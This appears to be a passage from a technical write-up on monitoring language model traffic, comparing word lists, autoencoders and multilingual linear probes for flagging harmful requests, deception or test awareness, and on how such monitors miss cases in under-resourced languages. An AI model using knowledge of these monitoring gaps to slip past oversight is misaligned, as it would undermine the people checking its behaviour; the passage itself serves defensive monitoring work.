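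Autoencoders require too much computation to run on all traffic. According to Anthropic, they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, whereas a word list adds a few percent to the work of producing one token. A developer could run the list on all traffic and the autoencoder only on what the list flags. This would remove some false alarms, but it would not catch cases the list missed. The developer could also run the autoencoder on a random sample of unflagged conversations in each language to get a rough idea of how many cases the list misses.

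### Training a probe on several languages

A linear probe is about as cheap to run as a single listed token. Training it on many languages discourages it from relying on features that separate harmful from harmless text only in English. The builder can also give each language its own constant:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b_L)$$

All languages share the weights $w$, so training has to find one direction that works for all of them, while $b_L$ corrects for languages whose scores are generally higher or lower. Each language should count equally in training. Otherwise, 10,000 English examples will outweigh 200 in Hausa, and the probe will end up much like one trained only on English.

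The closest published test evaluated a harm direction that Aziz and colleagues computed from ten languages. Its harmless prompts were probably too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and it covered harmful requests, not deception or test awareness. A stricter test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and train the probe several times, each time leaving out a different language and testing on it. If recall in Amharic is 85% with Amharic examples in the training set and 40% without them, the probe is unlikely to work in a language for which nobody has collected examples.
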